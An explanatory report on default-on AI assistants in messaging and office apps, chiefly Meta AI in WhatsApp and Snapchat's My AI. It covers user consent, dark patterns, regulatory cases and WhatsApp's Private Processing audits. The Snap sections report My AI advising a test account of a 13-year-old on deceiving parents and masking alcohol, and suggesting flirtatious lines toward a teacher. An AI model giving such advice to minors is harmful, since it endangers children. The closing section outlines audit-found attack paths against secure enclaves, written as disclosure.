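# Default-on AI features that cannot be turned off, and user consent

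## What default-on means and what users could consent to

In April 2025, a blue circle appeared at the bottom right of the chat list for many people in Europe using WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. Tapping it opened Meta AI, a chatbot that answers questions and makes pictures. The search bar where people looked up friends now read "Ask Meta AI or Search". No setting removed the button or the AI prompt in the search bar. In a statement for the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*, WhatsApp called the feature "entirely optional" and compared it to Status and Channels, two other permanent parts of the app.

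Since 2023, Snap has put a chatbot called My AI into Snapchat, Microsoft has put Copilot into its office programs, and Google has put Gemini into Gmail, Drive, Chrome and its texting app. These are embedded assistants, meaning AI chatbots inside a product that people use for something else. Most are default-on, meaning they are active or visible for every user unless the user acts to change that. Users' ability to change this varies widely. Companies tend to argue that an assistant nobody has to open is optional, while critics reply that people never agreed to a feature they cannot remove. Both can be true of the same feature, depending on what the user can refuse and what the user is supposed to have accepted.

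### Degrees of control

Guides and settings menus use "remove", "turn off", "hide" and "mute" loosely, and each leaves something different behind.

Full removal would take the assistant out of the product permanently. Snapchat comes closest to offering this, but only to paying users. According to fone.tips' *How to Remove My AI From Snapchat (Free or Plus 2026)* (2026), Snapchat Plus subscribers have a toggle that removes My AI from the chat list until they switch it back on. Free users can unpin the bot or clear it from the list, but it comes back when they next message it. Neither route deletes the data Snap has stored about the user, which takes a separate command. This how-to site is not a strong source, though its writers tried the steps on both kinds of account. The free options are fairly new. Android Authority's *How to get rid of My AI on Snapchat* said free users could not remove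 the bot at all, at a time when Plus cost $3.99 a month in the United States, so Snapchat was in effect charging people to remove it.

An off switch is a setting that stops a feature working and removes it from view. The Firefox browser has one. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced a single toggle, "Block AI enhancements", for the desktop version from 24 February 2026, and *AI controls are here for Firefox mobile* (2026) described similar controls that Mozilla brought to phones in May. The desktop toggle covers both current and future AI features, stops the pop-ups that advertise them, and keeps its setting through updates. If it covered only current features, users would have to check their settings again after every release. Users can also set features separately, for example to keep page translation but block the chatbot, but they still have to find the controls and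 change them.

Hiding an AI feature is weaker than turning it off. *I hate having Gemini in Google Messages* (Ellis, 2026) explains how to switch off the Gemini button that hovers over the list of texts in Google's messaging app. Even with the button off, Gemini still appears above the contacts when a user taps "Start chat", including for people who never opted into it.

In May 2024, Facebook and Instagram users could mute Meta AI in the search field for 15 minutes, for longer, or until they changed the setting (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta AI can answer search queries and recommend a cocktail bar*). Even after muting, the logo might still appear in place of the magnifying glass, and tapping it still opened the chatbot. Users could not disable the assistant's suggestions under posts in the Facebook feed. Meta may have changed these settings since.

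The lowest level of user control is none at all, as with Meta AI in WhatsApp. In *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp*, Medina (2026) went through the company's help pages in late November 2026, about nineteen months after the assistant's blue circle button reached Europe, and found no way to remove Meta AI or switch it off. Users can delete the chat from their phone and then send a typed command that makes Meta erase its own copy. This helps people who regret using the assistant, but it doesn't remove the button.

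### Five things a user might agree to

A company that adds an assistant to an app could ask users to consent to at least five things, and people on both sides of this argument say "consent" without specifying which they mean.

One is the feature's presence on the screen: the circle, the changed search bar, the chatbot at the top of the friends list. Someone who never taps them still has to see them and work around them.

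Users could also consent to the processing of what they type. WhatsApp protects messages between friends with end-to-end encryption, so that only the people in the chat can read them, but a question to Meta AI goes to Meta. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, told the BBC that one of the two ends in such a chat is Meta, not a friend. A user may tolerate the button without wanting to send Meta AI any messages, or may gladly ask it for a recipe but dislike where the button sits.

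How the company uses the text is a separate matter. Meta tells users that it uses their interactions with its AIs to improve those AIs, and that it personalises answers using their age, gender and activity, including the advertisements they look at. Answering a question and training the next model are different purposes, and choosing advertisements would be a third. Webwise's *Explained*, a guide from an Irish online-safety service, reports that WhatsApp gave users no way to hide or disable Meta AI, but that Meta offered people on Facebook and Instagram a form for objecting to the use of their public data in AI training. Filling in the form does not remove the WhatsApp button, and removing the button, had that been possible, would not have kept anybody's public posts out of training.

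The assistant can also receive messages from people who have not agreed to use it. Any member of a group chat can call up Meta AI by typing its name, and WhatsApp acknowledges that "you or a group participant" can start it. According to EFF, the American digital-rights group, the part of the conversation that goes to the assistant then loses its end-to-end encryption, and Meta can use it for training or whatever else its privacy policy allows. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy gives some protection, but it is off by default and users have to turn it on for each chat. Medina advises people who do not want a group message read to avoid mentioning the assistant. This is sound advice, but it works only if everyone else in the group follows it too.

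The last is a higher price. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) cites Microsoft's announcement in January 2025 that it was adding Copilot to Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raising their price by 30% for families and 43% for individuals. A subscriber might want Copilot only at the old price, or might not want it at all and pay the new price to keep using Word, and the payment does not show which.

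So consenting to one of these does not mean consenting to the rest, and a company that asks for a single consent to several of them learns little about what the person wanted. Ellis, for example, wanted Gemini to read a calendar, but Google's settings allowed that only together with access to Gmail, Docs, Drive, Keep and Tasks.

### Opt-in, opt-out and consent in law

An opt-in feature stays off until the user agrees to it, while an opt-out feature stays on until the user objects. The difference matters because people tend to keep whatever option is preset, even when they would prefer another, which researchers call the default effect. Firefox's toggle is an opt-out. The WhatsApp button is neither, since objecting to it changes nothing. A conversation with Meta AI is closer to an opt-in, because nothing reaches Meta until somebody writes to the assistant. Much of the dispute over the word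 "optional" arises because the company is describing the conversation and its critics are describing the button.

In the European Union and Britain, consent also has a strict legal meaning under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation, as reproduced in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How Informed Consent is described in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication that a person agrees to the processing of their personal data, made by a statement or other clear affirmative act. Thomas Helbing, a lawyer, notes in *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Somebody who leaves a preset option alone has therefore not consented in the legal sense.

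"Freely given" is the hardest of the four for a default-on product to meet. sstlaw.lu's *Data Protection*, a law firm's note on the guidelines that EU regulators adopted in May 2020, says that a person needs a genuine choice to decline without suffering for it. Regulators' guidelines on consent, in the copy on dataprotection.ro, divide this condition into imbalance of power, conditionality, granularity and detriment. Granularity matters for the five things above because a person should be able to say yes to one purpose and no to another. If a company puts its consent request inside a longer document, the GDPR also requires the request to be clearly distinguishable from the rest.

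Not every embedded assistant needs this kind of consent, however. The GDPR allows processing on any of several legal grounds, and consent is only one of them. A company may be able to argue that it has to process a question to provide the service the person asked for, or that it has a legitimate interest in doing so. The definition of consent also covers only the processing of personal data. A button that just sits on the screen processes none, so it may need no consent, but an app that records who taps the button is processing personal data. Consent law therefore mostly governs what companies do with people's words, and has little bearing on whether a company may put an assistant on their screen or raise their subscription price.

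Critics often use "consent" more broadly. In Dazed's *Welcome to the tech consent crisis* (2026), Georgetown University professor Meg Leta Jones says that consent also has to be revocable, and that technology companies' consent requests usually fail at least a couple of the conditions. For a button that nobody can remove, this is a moral standard, and a company can fall short of it without breaking data-protection law.

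### A catalogue of imposed features

A dark pattern, also called deceptive design, is an interface design that deceives or manipulates users or impairs their free choice. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, three French researchers in human-computer interaction, examined whether the sudden spread of AI buttons fitted that description. From September 2024 they took a screenshot of every new AI-related change they came across in the software they used. They also gathered cases from social media, from colleagues, family and friends, and through open calls on the social network Mastodon. In four months they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 interfaces. They kept only features that the maker presented as "AI", in software that had previously worked without generative AI. They then grouped the examples, tagged the groups with labels such as "takes up space" and "unremovable", checked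 the tags against the whole collection, and compared the result with a classification of dark patterns that Colin Gray and colleagues had published in 2024.

Several of the patterns concern how much space and attention AI features take up. In the note-taking program Notion, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar. Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI and, after users closed it, showed a tooltip about the same feature. WhatsApp's search bar, built for finding contacts and conversations, also led to Meta AI. Beignon and colleagues match these to known patterns such as "visual prominence" and "nagging".

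In other examples, the AI feature gets in the user's way. In Notion, pressing the space bar, surely the most used key in a writing program, could open the AI assistant, while every other command needed a slash. The French search engine Qwant put a large AI answer above its ordinary results, so people had to scroll further to reach them.

The three researchers classify AI that is on by default under "bad defaults". The sports app Strava added AI comments to people's workouts with no way to turn them off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and viewers could turn the dubbing off for individual videos but, as far as the researchers could tell, not for all videos at once. New Notion databases came with an AI summary field, which users could only "ignore", though they could delete any other field. Where an app did let people decline, the option was often worded as a postponement, such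 as "maybe later".

The pattern that matters most for messaging apps is presenting the assistant as a contact. Snapchat made My AI look like a conversation with a friend, but kept it at the top of the chat list even for people who had never used it, while ordinary chats move down when nobody writes in them. Beignon and colleagues connect this to a wider habit of presenting AI as a helpful colleague, with names like Copilot and Companion, and as magic, with sparkle icons. WhatsApp has since taken the contact idea further. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) reported in November 2026 that a test version lets users keep separate Meta AI conversations in the chat list, each with its own name and profile photo.

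The catalogue shows that these designs exist across a wide range of companies, but not how common they are. The three researchers give no counts or percentages because their sample leans towards the apps they use, which are mostly American. The same three people gathered, grouped and labelled the examples. Some entries were out of date before they submitted the paper, and the Snapchat entry is now further out of date if free users can unpin the bot. Most importantly, they did not measure the designs' effects. They suggest, plausibly, that people click on AI features out of curiosity or by mistake, but they did not observe anyone doing so. They leave the questions of whether users notice these designs and what difference the designs make to later studies.

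Two other features of the study limit its support for the critics. The researchers object to defaults mainly on environmental grounds, partly because defaults increase the use of an energy-hungry technology, and readers who doubt this will find some of the labels harsh. The researchers also concede that the word "deceptive" fits poorly, since people generally know that they are using an AI feature. Their concern is that companies use their hold over users to push them into it. They make no claim about motives, and allow that some designers may simply want to make AI accessible to newcomers.

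### Whether "optional" is the right word

The companies have a better case than their critics usually allow. WhatsApp says that people have to open a chat or send a message before anything happens, that Meta cannot start the conversation for them, and that someone who never engages with the assistant remains unknown to it. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) makes it a design principle that using Meta AI there "must be optional". Apps also change all the time. WhatsApp added Status and Channels without a user vote, and few people would want an app that needed approval from three billion users for every new button. Putting a feature in plain sight also helps people discover it.

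That answers the charge that WhatsApp forces people to talk to a chatbot, but it does not quite answer the other complaints. One is about attention, since the assistant takes up screen space that something else could use. The loss is real but small for a single circle, and Status and Channels cause the same sort of loss, so the company's comparison holds on this point.

Accidental use is a more serious objection, and the comparison with Status is weaker there. Status has its own place in the app, while Meta AI also sits in the search bar, which people already used for other things. Medina warns readers who type a name to find a chat to make sure they pick the chat and not the Meta AI suggestion. Opening Status by mistake might show the user someone's photos, but a mistake in the search bar can send the user's words to Meta, which cannot read the rest of the app. The long notice that Meta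 shows before the first question will prevent some of these mistakes, at least the first time. Nobody outside the company seems to have counted how many remain.

Critics also object that users have no way to say no. "No one should be forced to use AI," Shrishak told the BBC. Strictly speaking, WhatsApp doesn't force anyone to use it, but people can refuse the feature only by leaving the app, and for many people that means leaving the place where their family and colleagues are. Helen Hester, a professor at the University of West London, argued to Dazed that people cannot meaningfully consent when refusing means losing access to social life. Her argument is strong for WhatsApp but weaker for Notion or Strava, which most people could drop with little trouble. It also applies to any change that a dominant messaging app makes, not just to AI features.

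A working off switch would remove most of this disagreement, and companies know how to build one, as Mozilla did. Meta had built at least a partial one by November 2023, when SamMobile (2023) reported that a test version of WhatsApp for Android had a setting that removed the Meta AI button from the chats tab. Three years later, Medina looked for a way to remove the assistant and found none.

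## Snapchat's My AI and the regulators who examined it

Snapchat users had an embedded assistant, My AI, before most people had used one. Britain's data-protection regulator was investigating it by June 2023, and American regulators and several states followed. Most of them asked whether Snap had tested the chatbot properly and whether it was safe for teenagers, but few asked whether users could refuse it.

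### How My AI reached everyone

Snap launched My AI for Snapchat Plus subscribers on 27 February 2023 and gave it to all users on 19 April. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, gives both dates in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). Fortune (2023) also reported the wider release on 19 April, when Snap announced it at its Partner Summit. Some later accounts, including a lawsuit by the state of Utah, put the launch in May, which looks like a mistake.

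Between the two releases, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried the chatbot from an account set up for a 13-year-old. The Texas Attorney General's complaint, *State of Texas v. Snap Inc* (2026), quotes his results, in which My AI gave advice on masking the smell of alcohol and cannabis, deceiving parents, and having sex for the first time with a 31-year-old partner. Fowler's column appeared on 14 March, five weeks before Snap put the chatbot at the top of everybody's chat list.

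At first, only paying subscribers could remove My AI. Snap's help text, quoted in Dexerto's *How to delete My AI on Snapchat*, listed the ability to "unpin or remove My AI" as a subscriber benefit. SlashGear's *Here's How To Remove 'My AI' Chatbot From Your Chat Screen* adds that the chatbot came back if the subscription lapsed, so users who did not want it had to keep paying.

It is hard to say when Snap relaxed this restriction for free users. Social Media Today reported, in an undated article from when Snap had 900 million monthly users, that they still could not remove My AI, but that Snap was testing a version that would automatically unpin it for people who never used it. That design would have been unusual because it treats ignoring a feature as declining it. The same article says more than 500 million people had used My AI and concludes that most users probably wouldn't remove it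 if they could. The usage figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because people will send many curious or accidental messages to a chatbot pinned above their friends.

On 30 June 2025, the Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its complaint against Snap that the company "now allows users to clear conversations or unpin the feature". The fone.tips guide shows that free accounts could still do both in 2026, but according to Techpoint Africa, neither step disables My AI.

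### The British investigation

According to the ICO, My AI was the first generative AI inside any big messaging app in Britain, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in May 2023. The ICO opened its investigation in June over concerns that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to people's data.

Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU regulation, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must at least describe the processing and its purposes, consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out the measures the organisation will take against those risks. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation has not managed to reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult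 the regulator before it starts the processing.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice alleging breaches of both articles. Such a notice warns that the regulator may act and gives the company a chance to reply first. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) reports the provisional finding that Snap's pre-launch risk assessment did not adequately address the risks generative AI posed to people's data, especially children's. The ICO said the assessment was particularly important because the technology was new and Snap was processing the personal data of children aged 13 to 17. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, called the shortcoming "a worrying failure". The announcement did not list the particular risks that Snap had allegedly missed for this age group.

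If the ICO had confirmed the notice, Snap might have had to stop offering My AI to anyone in the United Kingdom until it had done an adequate assessment. That would have temporarily removed the chatbot for people who liked it as well as for those who had never wanted it.

Snap revised its assessment, and on 21 May 2024 the ICO announced that it had closed the investigation. It said Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and shown that it had put appropriate safeguards in place. Stephen Almond, the ICO's director of regulatory risk, said the case should be "a warning shot for industry". The ICO's *Snap My AI decision* (2024), a summary dated 19 June, reports that Snap did not infringe Article 36 by launching without consulting the regulator. The ICO said the revised assessment "now complies" with Article 35, but did not say whether the original one broke the law.

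The ICO never decided whether a company may lawfully give people an assistant that they cannot remove. Article 35 requires a company to assess and document the risks, which it can do well even for a chatbot that users cannot turn off. The ICO's published account does not mention removal, the assistant's pinned position or the subscription that let users unpin it. The notice also did not rest on the Children's Code, the ICO's design standards for online services that children use.

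The assessment arguably had to address whether users should be able to remove My AI. It had to cover necessity and measures that would reduce the risk, and letting users remove the chatbot looks like such a measure, especially for a 13-year-old. The ICO could therefore have asked Snap why My AI had to sit at the top of every child's chat list. Its announcements do not make clear whether anyone asked, and free users do not seem to have gained a way to remove the chatbot when the case closed.

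The timing also favoured Snap. The company was supposed to have an assessment that met the legal standard before it released My AI, but the ICO declared itself satisfied only thirteen months after the general release. No order interrupted the service in the meantime.

### The referral in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, examined My AI as a result of an older case. In 2014 Snap, then called Snapchat, settled FTC charges that it had misled users, notably about whether their messages really disappeared. The settlement placed the company under an order. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) says that the investigation began with a review of Snap's compliance with that order and then extended to other possible violations of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

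On 16 January 2025 the FTC announced that it had "reason to believe Snap is violating or is about to violate the law" and had referred a complaint to the Department of Justice about the deployment of My AI and its alleged risks and harms to young users. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains that the FTC has to refer such cases when a company has violated a settlement or when the agency wants civil penalties. The article describes the complaint as a potential child-privacy case and points to the federal law that requires parents' consent before a company collects data from children under 13. The FTC's statement does not name that law.

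The FTC does not usually disclose a referral, and it did not publish the complaint. MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges* noted that the agency did not specify how the chatbot may have harmed anyone. Nobody outside the case can tell whether the complaint covered My AI's pinned position or the paid removal option.

The Commission's three Democratic members voted for the referral at a closed meeting that its two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, did not attend. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called the meeting "farcical" and argued that the complaint misread the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment. He promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department ever filed the complaint. Holyoak (2025) objected that Lina Khan, the chair, had disclosed a pending referral at all. The timing gave the objections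 some force, since the referral came in the last week of the Biden administration, when Ferguson was about to take over as chair.

Snap made similar points in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s AI Chatbot to Justice Department*. The company said the FTC had ignored its safety efforts, relied on inaccuracies and failed "to identify any tangible harm". It also said the complaint raised "serious First Amendment concerns".

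Neither Ferguson nor Snap spelled out the free-speech argument in these short statements. Presumably it is that a chatbot's answers are speech, so a government that penalises a company for what its chatbot tells teenagers is regulating speech by its content. American courts have not settled how far free-speech protection covers machine-generated text. Even if such text is protected, the argument is much weaker against a rule requiring an off switch, because that rule would not dictate what My AI says to the people who keep it.

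Snap has another defence that might apply more broadly. In a federal complaint against Utah officials, Snap (2025) argued that decisions about who can use Snapchat, how they use it and what they see there fall under Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for material their users post. If a court accepted a broad version of this argument, it could cover the layout of the chat list. It applies less clearly to My AI's answers, because no other user wrote them.

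As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Justice Department has filed the referred complaint or formally dropped it. Swift (2025), in *Snap warns of continued regulatory risk from US 'My AI' chatbot probe*, reported in August 2025 that Snap had told investors My AI was still under scrutiny from American regulators. The FTC has since started a separate, wider inquiry into chatbots and young people.

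### What the states allege

State attorneys general have been more active, with at least five states suing Snap over Snapchat's effects on minors in lawsuits that mention My AI. Utah's lawsuit, filed on 30 June 2025, appears to be the only one that raises the issue of removing My AI.

Utah alleges that Snap uses dark patterns to get information out of children, citing as evidence that My AI is "automatically enabled for all Snapchat users", sits above their human friends in the chat list and "cannot be removed from the app". The last claim is accurate if it refers strictly to the app and not the chat list. Subscribers could already take the chatbot off their chat list, but this paid toggle hides My AI without taking it out of Snapchat. Utah concedes in the same paragraph that users could by then unpin the chatbot, though it maintains that My AI stayed prominent at the top.

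Utah's investigators also tested the pop-up of safety disclaimers that My AI shows on first use. They found that they could restart the app and start chatting without pressing "okay", so using My AI did not show that a person had agreed to anything. In other tests, My AI kept chatting with a user who claimed to be eight, five years below Snapchat's minimum age, and suggested flirtatious lines for a 15-year-old to use on an adult teacher. The state chose and ran these tests for a lawsuit, but its complaint reproduces screenshots of several of the exchanges.

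Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted, exposing “reckless” AI rollout* reports that senior engineering managers at Snap called the My AI rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing, and that employees warned the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Utah chose these quotations, so they may not represent what most people at Snap thought. Like the British case, they still bear on how carefully Snap examined the chatbot before switching it on for everyone.

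According to Utah, Snap told users in its privacy policy that it did not share private communications with service providers, while what they typed to My AI went to OpenAI, whose technology runs the chatbot. Snap mentioned OpenAI only on a support page that was hard to find. Snap also sent data from the chats to Microsoft's advertising business, which supplies sponsored links inside the replies. My AI could use a person's location even in Ghost Mode, the setting that hides it from friends. Snap discloses on its website that Ghost Mode limits sharing with friends and not with Snapchat itself, but a teenager would probably assume from the name that it does both.

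None of Utah's three claims rests only on whether users can remove My AI. The first two are that Snap's addictive and dangerous features are an unconscionable business practice and that Snap deceived families about safety. The third is under the Utah Consumer Privacy Act, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind under that law. Utah alleges that Snap did not tell people enough about its data collection or give them and their parents a chance to opt out of sharing sensitive data. East Idaho News' *Utah sues Snapchat, claiming its features keep kids addicted* specifies that this covers data My AI collects. If Utah won on this claim, the natural remedy would be a data opt-out, which could leave the chatbot in place. Castle Country Radio quotes a Snap spokesperson who called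 the allegations about My AI "misleading".

The other states use My AI as evidence for different complaints. In February 2026, Texas cited Fowler's test to argue that Snapchat's 12+ age rating in Apple's app store was deceptive because Snap had released the chatbot to young users without adequate vetting. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Sues Snap, Inc. for Putting Minors at Risk* (2026), which announced a suit on 25 June, lists "an untested My AI chatbot" among the harms, alongside sextortion and drug dealing. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Snap, Inc* (2026), from August, gives My AI a single paragraph in its overview of Snapchat, observing that people exchange messages with it "in the same way as any other Snapchat Friend".

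West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026, and its complaint covers the rollout in more detail. According to *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the state alleges that the release to subscribers was a "soft" launch that included thousands of teenagers, which Snap described as a way to "test new features at scale". It also alleges that Snap then released the chatbot to every minor on the app after only brief testing. On this account, Snapchat Plus subscribers in February 2023 were the trial group, and Snap had only seven weeks of findings from them when it made My AI the default for everyone else. The state wants civil penalties, a permanent injunction and court-ordered safety changes. Bot Mutiny's summary does not mention a demand that Snap let users remove the chatbot.

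## Meta AI in WhatsApp

Eleven months after the ICO closed its case against Snap, the BBC asked the regulator about Meta AI, which had just appeared in WhatsApp. The ICO said it would "continue to monitor" the assistant's adoption there and the use of people's data. The assistant raises a difficulty specific to WhatsApp, whose main promise to its three billion users is that nobody outside a chat, including the company, can read it. Meta AI runs on the company's servers and has to process at least a user's request before it can answer.

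### Ways into the assistant

Meta AI reached WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025, according to heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats*. Meta released it in stages, which is probably why many people first noticed the blue circle button in April. Some accounts still lacked the button in late November 2026, as Medina points out, so two people in the same country can have different versions of the app without either having chosen it.

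At first, European users could reach the assistant by tapping the button, using the search bar, or typing "@Meta AI" in a chat. WhatsApp then added ways to reach it from a message, which someone else may have written. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.18.8* described a June 2025 test that let people forward messages and media to Meta AI, a feature that may also have been reaching ordinary users. In August, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.23.24*, some testers found an "Ask Meta AI" option in the menu for individual messages, which opens a chat with the assistant linked to that message.

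Other features work on the user's chats directly. Message Summaries, which WhatsApp announced in June 2025, condenses unread messages, and Writing Help suggests changes to a draft. In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with the assistant, and in June it began testing Side Chat. In Side Chat, swiping left in a conversation opens a private panel where Meta AI can answer questions about the conversation. *Whatsapp Introduces New Side Chat with Meta AI* (Mallick, 2026) gives the example of a person who looks up a restaurant's opening hours in the panel while planning a visit with friends.

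Separate named chats with Meta AI appeared in a test version in November 2026. They grew out of an earlier system of threads, which users could find only by opening the Meta AI conversation first. The new chats sit in the main list among friends and family, with the chatbot's logo over the profile picture, and come with a filter for AI chats. Users can move this filter to a separate section for a cleaner list, according to WABetaInfo, but they can't move the blue circle.

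In total, WhatsApp has about ten ways to open Meta AI, some still in testing. Over the same period, WhatsApp kept calling Meta AI optional and did not add instructions for removing it to its help pages.

### What reaches Meta

End-to-end encryption scrambles each message on the sender's phone, and WhatsApp's servers have no key to unscramble it. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) stress that outsiders should not be able to learn anything about a message's content, even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. By that standard, a company that could read a summary of a private chat would have broken the guarantee of end-to-end encryption, even if it never saw the original messages.

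Meta receives the messages people send to Meta AI. WhatsApp compares this to messaging a person or a business, and advises people to send only what they are "comfortable with it remembering". Using the assistant can also involve data beyond the message. WhatsApp says that other Meta apps can use its personal data for only three purposes, one of which is to provide optional features such as Meta AI. People who link their WhatsApp account to Facebook or Instagram can also have the assistant personalise its answers with information they shared on those apps.

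The search bar lets users search their chats and ask Meta AI questions. Only the participants' phones hold readable copies of their chats, so a search for an old message has to run on the phone. The search terms stay on the phone unless the user submits them to Meta AI.

A rumour has circulated since April 2025 that Meta's AI can read people's private conversations unless they turn on a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. EFF called the viral post false, and The Quint, an Indian news site, reached the same conclusion in a fact-check. The assistant receives what people write to it, mention it in, or share with it. The rumour plausibly began with the summary feature, which sends the text of a chat through Meta's servers, but only when someone chooses to use it, and Meta says it cannot read the text. People who turn the setting on everywhere because of the rumour also stop their photos from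 saving automatically.

### Other people's messages

The setting does guard against other members of the chat passing messages to the assistant. Without it, if Ruth told a support group about a new diagnosis, Daniel, another member, could pass her message to the assistant to learn more about it.

Daniel could type "@Meta AI" in the group and ask about the illness, and everyone would see the question and the answer. According to WhatsApp's help pages, Meta would receive the message that mentions the assistant but not the rest of the group's conversation. Daniel's question might well repeat what Ruth had disclosed, though.

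If Daniel forwarded Ruth's message to Meta AI instead, Meta would receive her exact words, and WABetaInfo warns that Meta may use such content to improve its AI. Ruth could not see this happen, because it would be in Daniel's own chat with the assistant. With Side Chat, Daniel could ask about the whole conversation, also without Ruth seeing, but Meta says that nobody at the company could read the messages and that nothing would remain afterwards. Of the three options, forwarding is the worst for Ruth, because Meta gets her words and she has no way of knowing.

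In each case WhatsApp asks only for Daniel's agreement. It tells users that if they talk to Meta AI in a group, Meta receives "what you or others send it". Before their first question, users see a notice advising them not to share sensitive topics "about others or yourself" that they don't want the AI to keep and use. This leaves Daniel to protect Ruth's privacy. His tap cannot legally count as Ruth's consent, because her illness is her personal data and consent has to come from her. The processing may still be lawful, since Meta could rely on another legal ground, but the company cannot say that everyone concerned agreed.

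The best defense of WhatsApp is that encryption never protected people from those they were talking to. Daniel could always have read Ruth's message aloud, taken a screenshot, or pasted it into another company's chatbot. Ruth took that risk by posting in the group, and no setting can remove it. This defense is weaker for the forwarding option, because WhatsApp itself put it beside the message and it sends Ruth's words to the company the encryption is supposed to shut out. Knodel and colleagues also raise a concern about scale, since building an assistant into a messaging app creates regular flows of data between systems that used to be separate.

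Daniel can undo some of this by typing commands that erase Meta's copy. One command covers all his conversations with the assistant, including those in groups. Ruth cannot send a command from Daniel's private chat with Meta AI.

Ruth can turn on Advanced Chat Privacy beforehand. WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) announced the setting on 23 April 2025, within weeks of the blue circle's arrival in Europe, and recommended it for this kind of group, where members discuss health without knowing one another closely. Once someone turns it on, members cannot export the chat or use its messages for AI features, and their phones stop saving its photos and videos automatically. @Meta AI mentions and Side Chat also stop working.

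The protection works chat by chat, so Ruth would have to repeat the steps in every group and individual conversation. By default any member can turn it off again, but WhatsApp then notifies everyone in the chat, as iDownloadBlog's *How to block others from exporting your WhatsApp chats and media* explains. A group's administrators can reserve the control for themselves by changing the "Edit Group Settings" permission. In a chat between two people, neither can stop the other from turning the protection off.

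Advanced Chat Privacy also leaves gaps. Members can still take screenshots or retype someone else's message into their own chat with the assistant. Galaxus' *WhatsApp's new Advanced Chat Privacy* says that nobody can activate Meta AI in a protected chat, while EFF says more cautiously that the setting disables "some" Meta AI features. The setting does not remove the blue circle or the search bar.

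WhatsApp also put three unrelated protections behind one switch, so a family that wants its holiday photos saved automatically but no assistant in the chat cannot have both. A separate switch for AI would solve this. If AI were off in every new group until the members agreed to it, Ruth would avoid the risk without having to know about it. The drawback is that someone who wanted a quick answer about a restaurant would have to ask the group first, which for most groups would be a nuisance with little benefit.

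### Private Processing

Summaries pose a harder problem than mentions because the feature has to read whole conversations. Models that summarise well generally need more computing power than a phone has, but sending readable messages to Meta would defeat the encryption. To address this, Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that even the server's owner should not be able to look into.

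When a user requests a summary, the phone first collects an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. The request passes through a relay run by an outside company, Fastly, so that Meta does not see the phone's IP address. Before sending any messages, the phone requires an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software in the sealed environment, and compares it with a log kept by another company, Cloudflare. The phone should send nothing if the check fails. Otherwise, it encrypts the selected messages with a key that only the phone and the sealed environment have. The model writes the summary inside the environment and returns it encrypted, and the system keeps no copy.

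Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, acknowledges that Private Processing aims for the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption but "is backed by different technology which requires different security guarantees". With end-to-end encryption, the keys stay on the participants' phones. With Private Processing, users also rely on AMD's and Nvidia's chips to work as intended and on Meta to run the software it has logged. AMD does not promise to block certain side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces a chip leaves as it computes. The memory on the Nvidia chips that Meta uses is not encrypted, and neither are some of the links between them. To protect those links, Meta relies partly on their speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

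Two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, have examined the system for Meta. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review that took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, the review found a strong privacy design but also critical dependencies and remaining openings for attack. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems found before the launch, eight of them of high severity. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the two firms found 49 problems in total.

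Some of the problems undermined Meta's claim that not even Meta can read the messages. In one, the system loaded certain configuration files after taking the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to add code that copied every message to a secret server, and users' phones would still have received a valid fingerprint. In another, the attestation was not tied to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into one sealed environment once could have reused its attestation indefinitely on a fake server to collect messages from anyone whose phone trusted that server.

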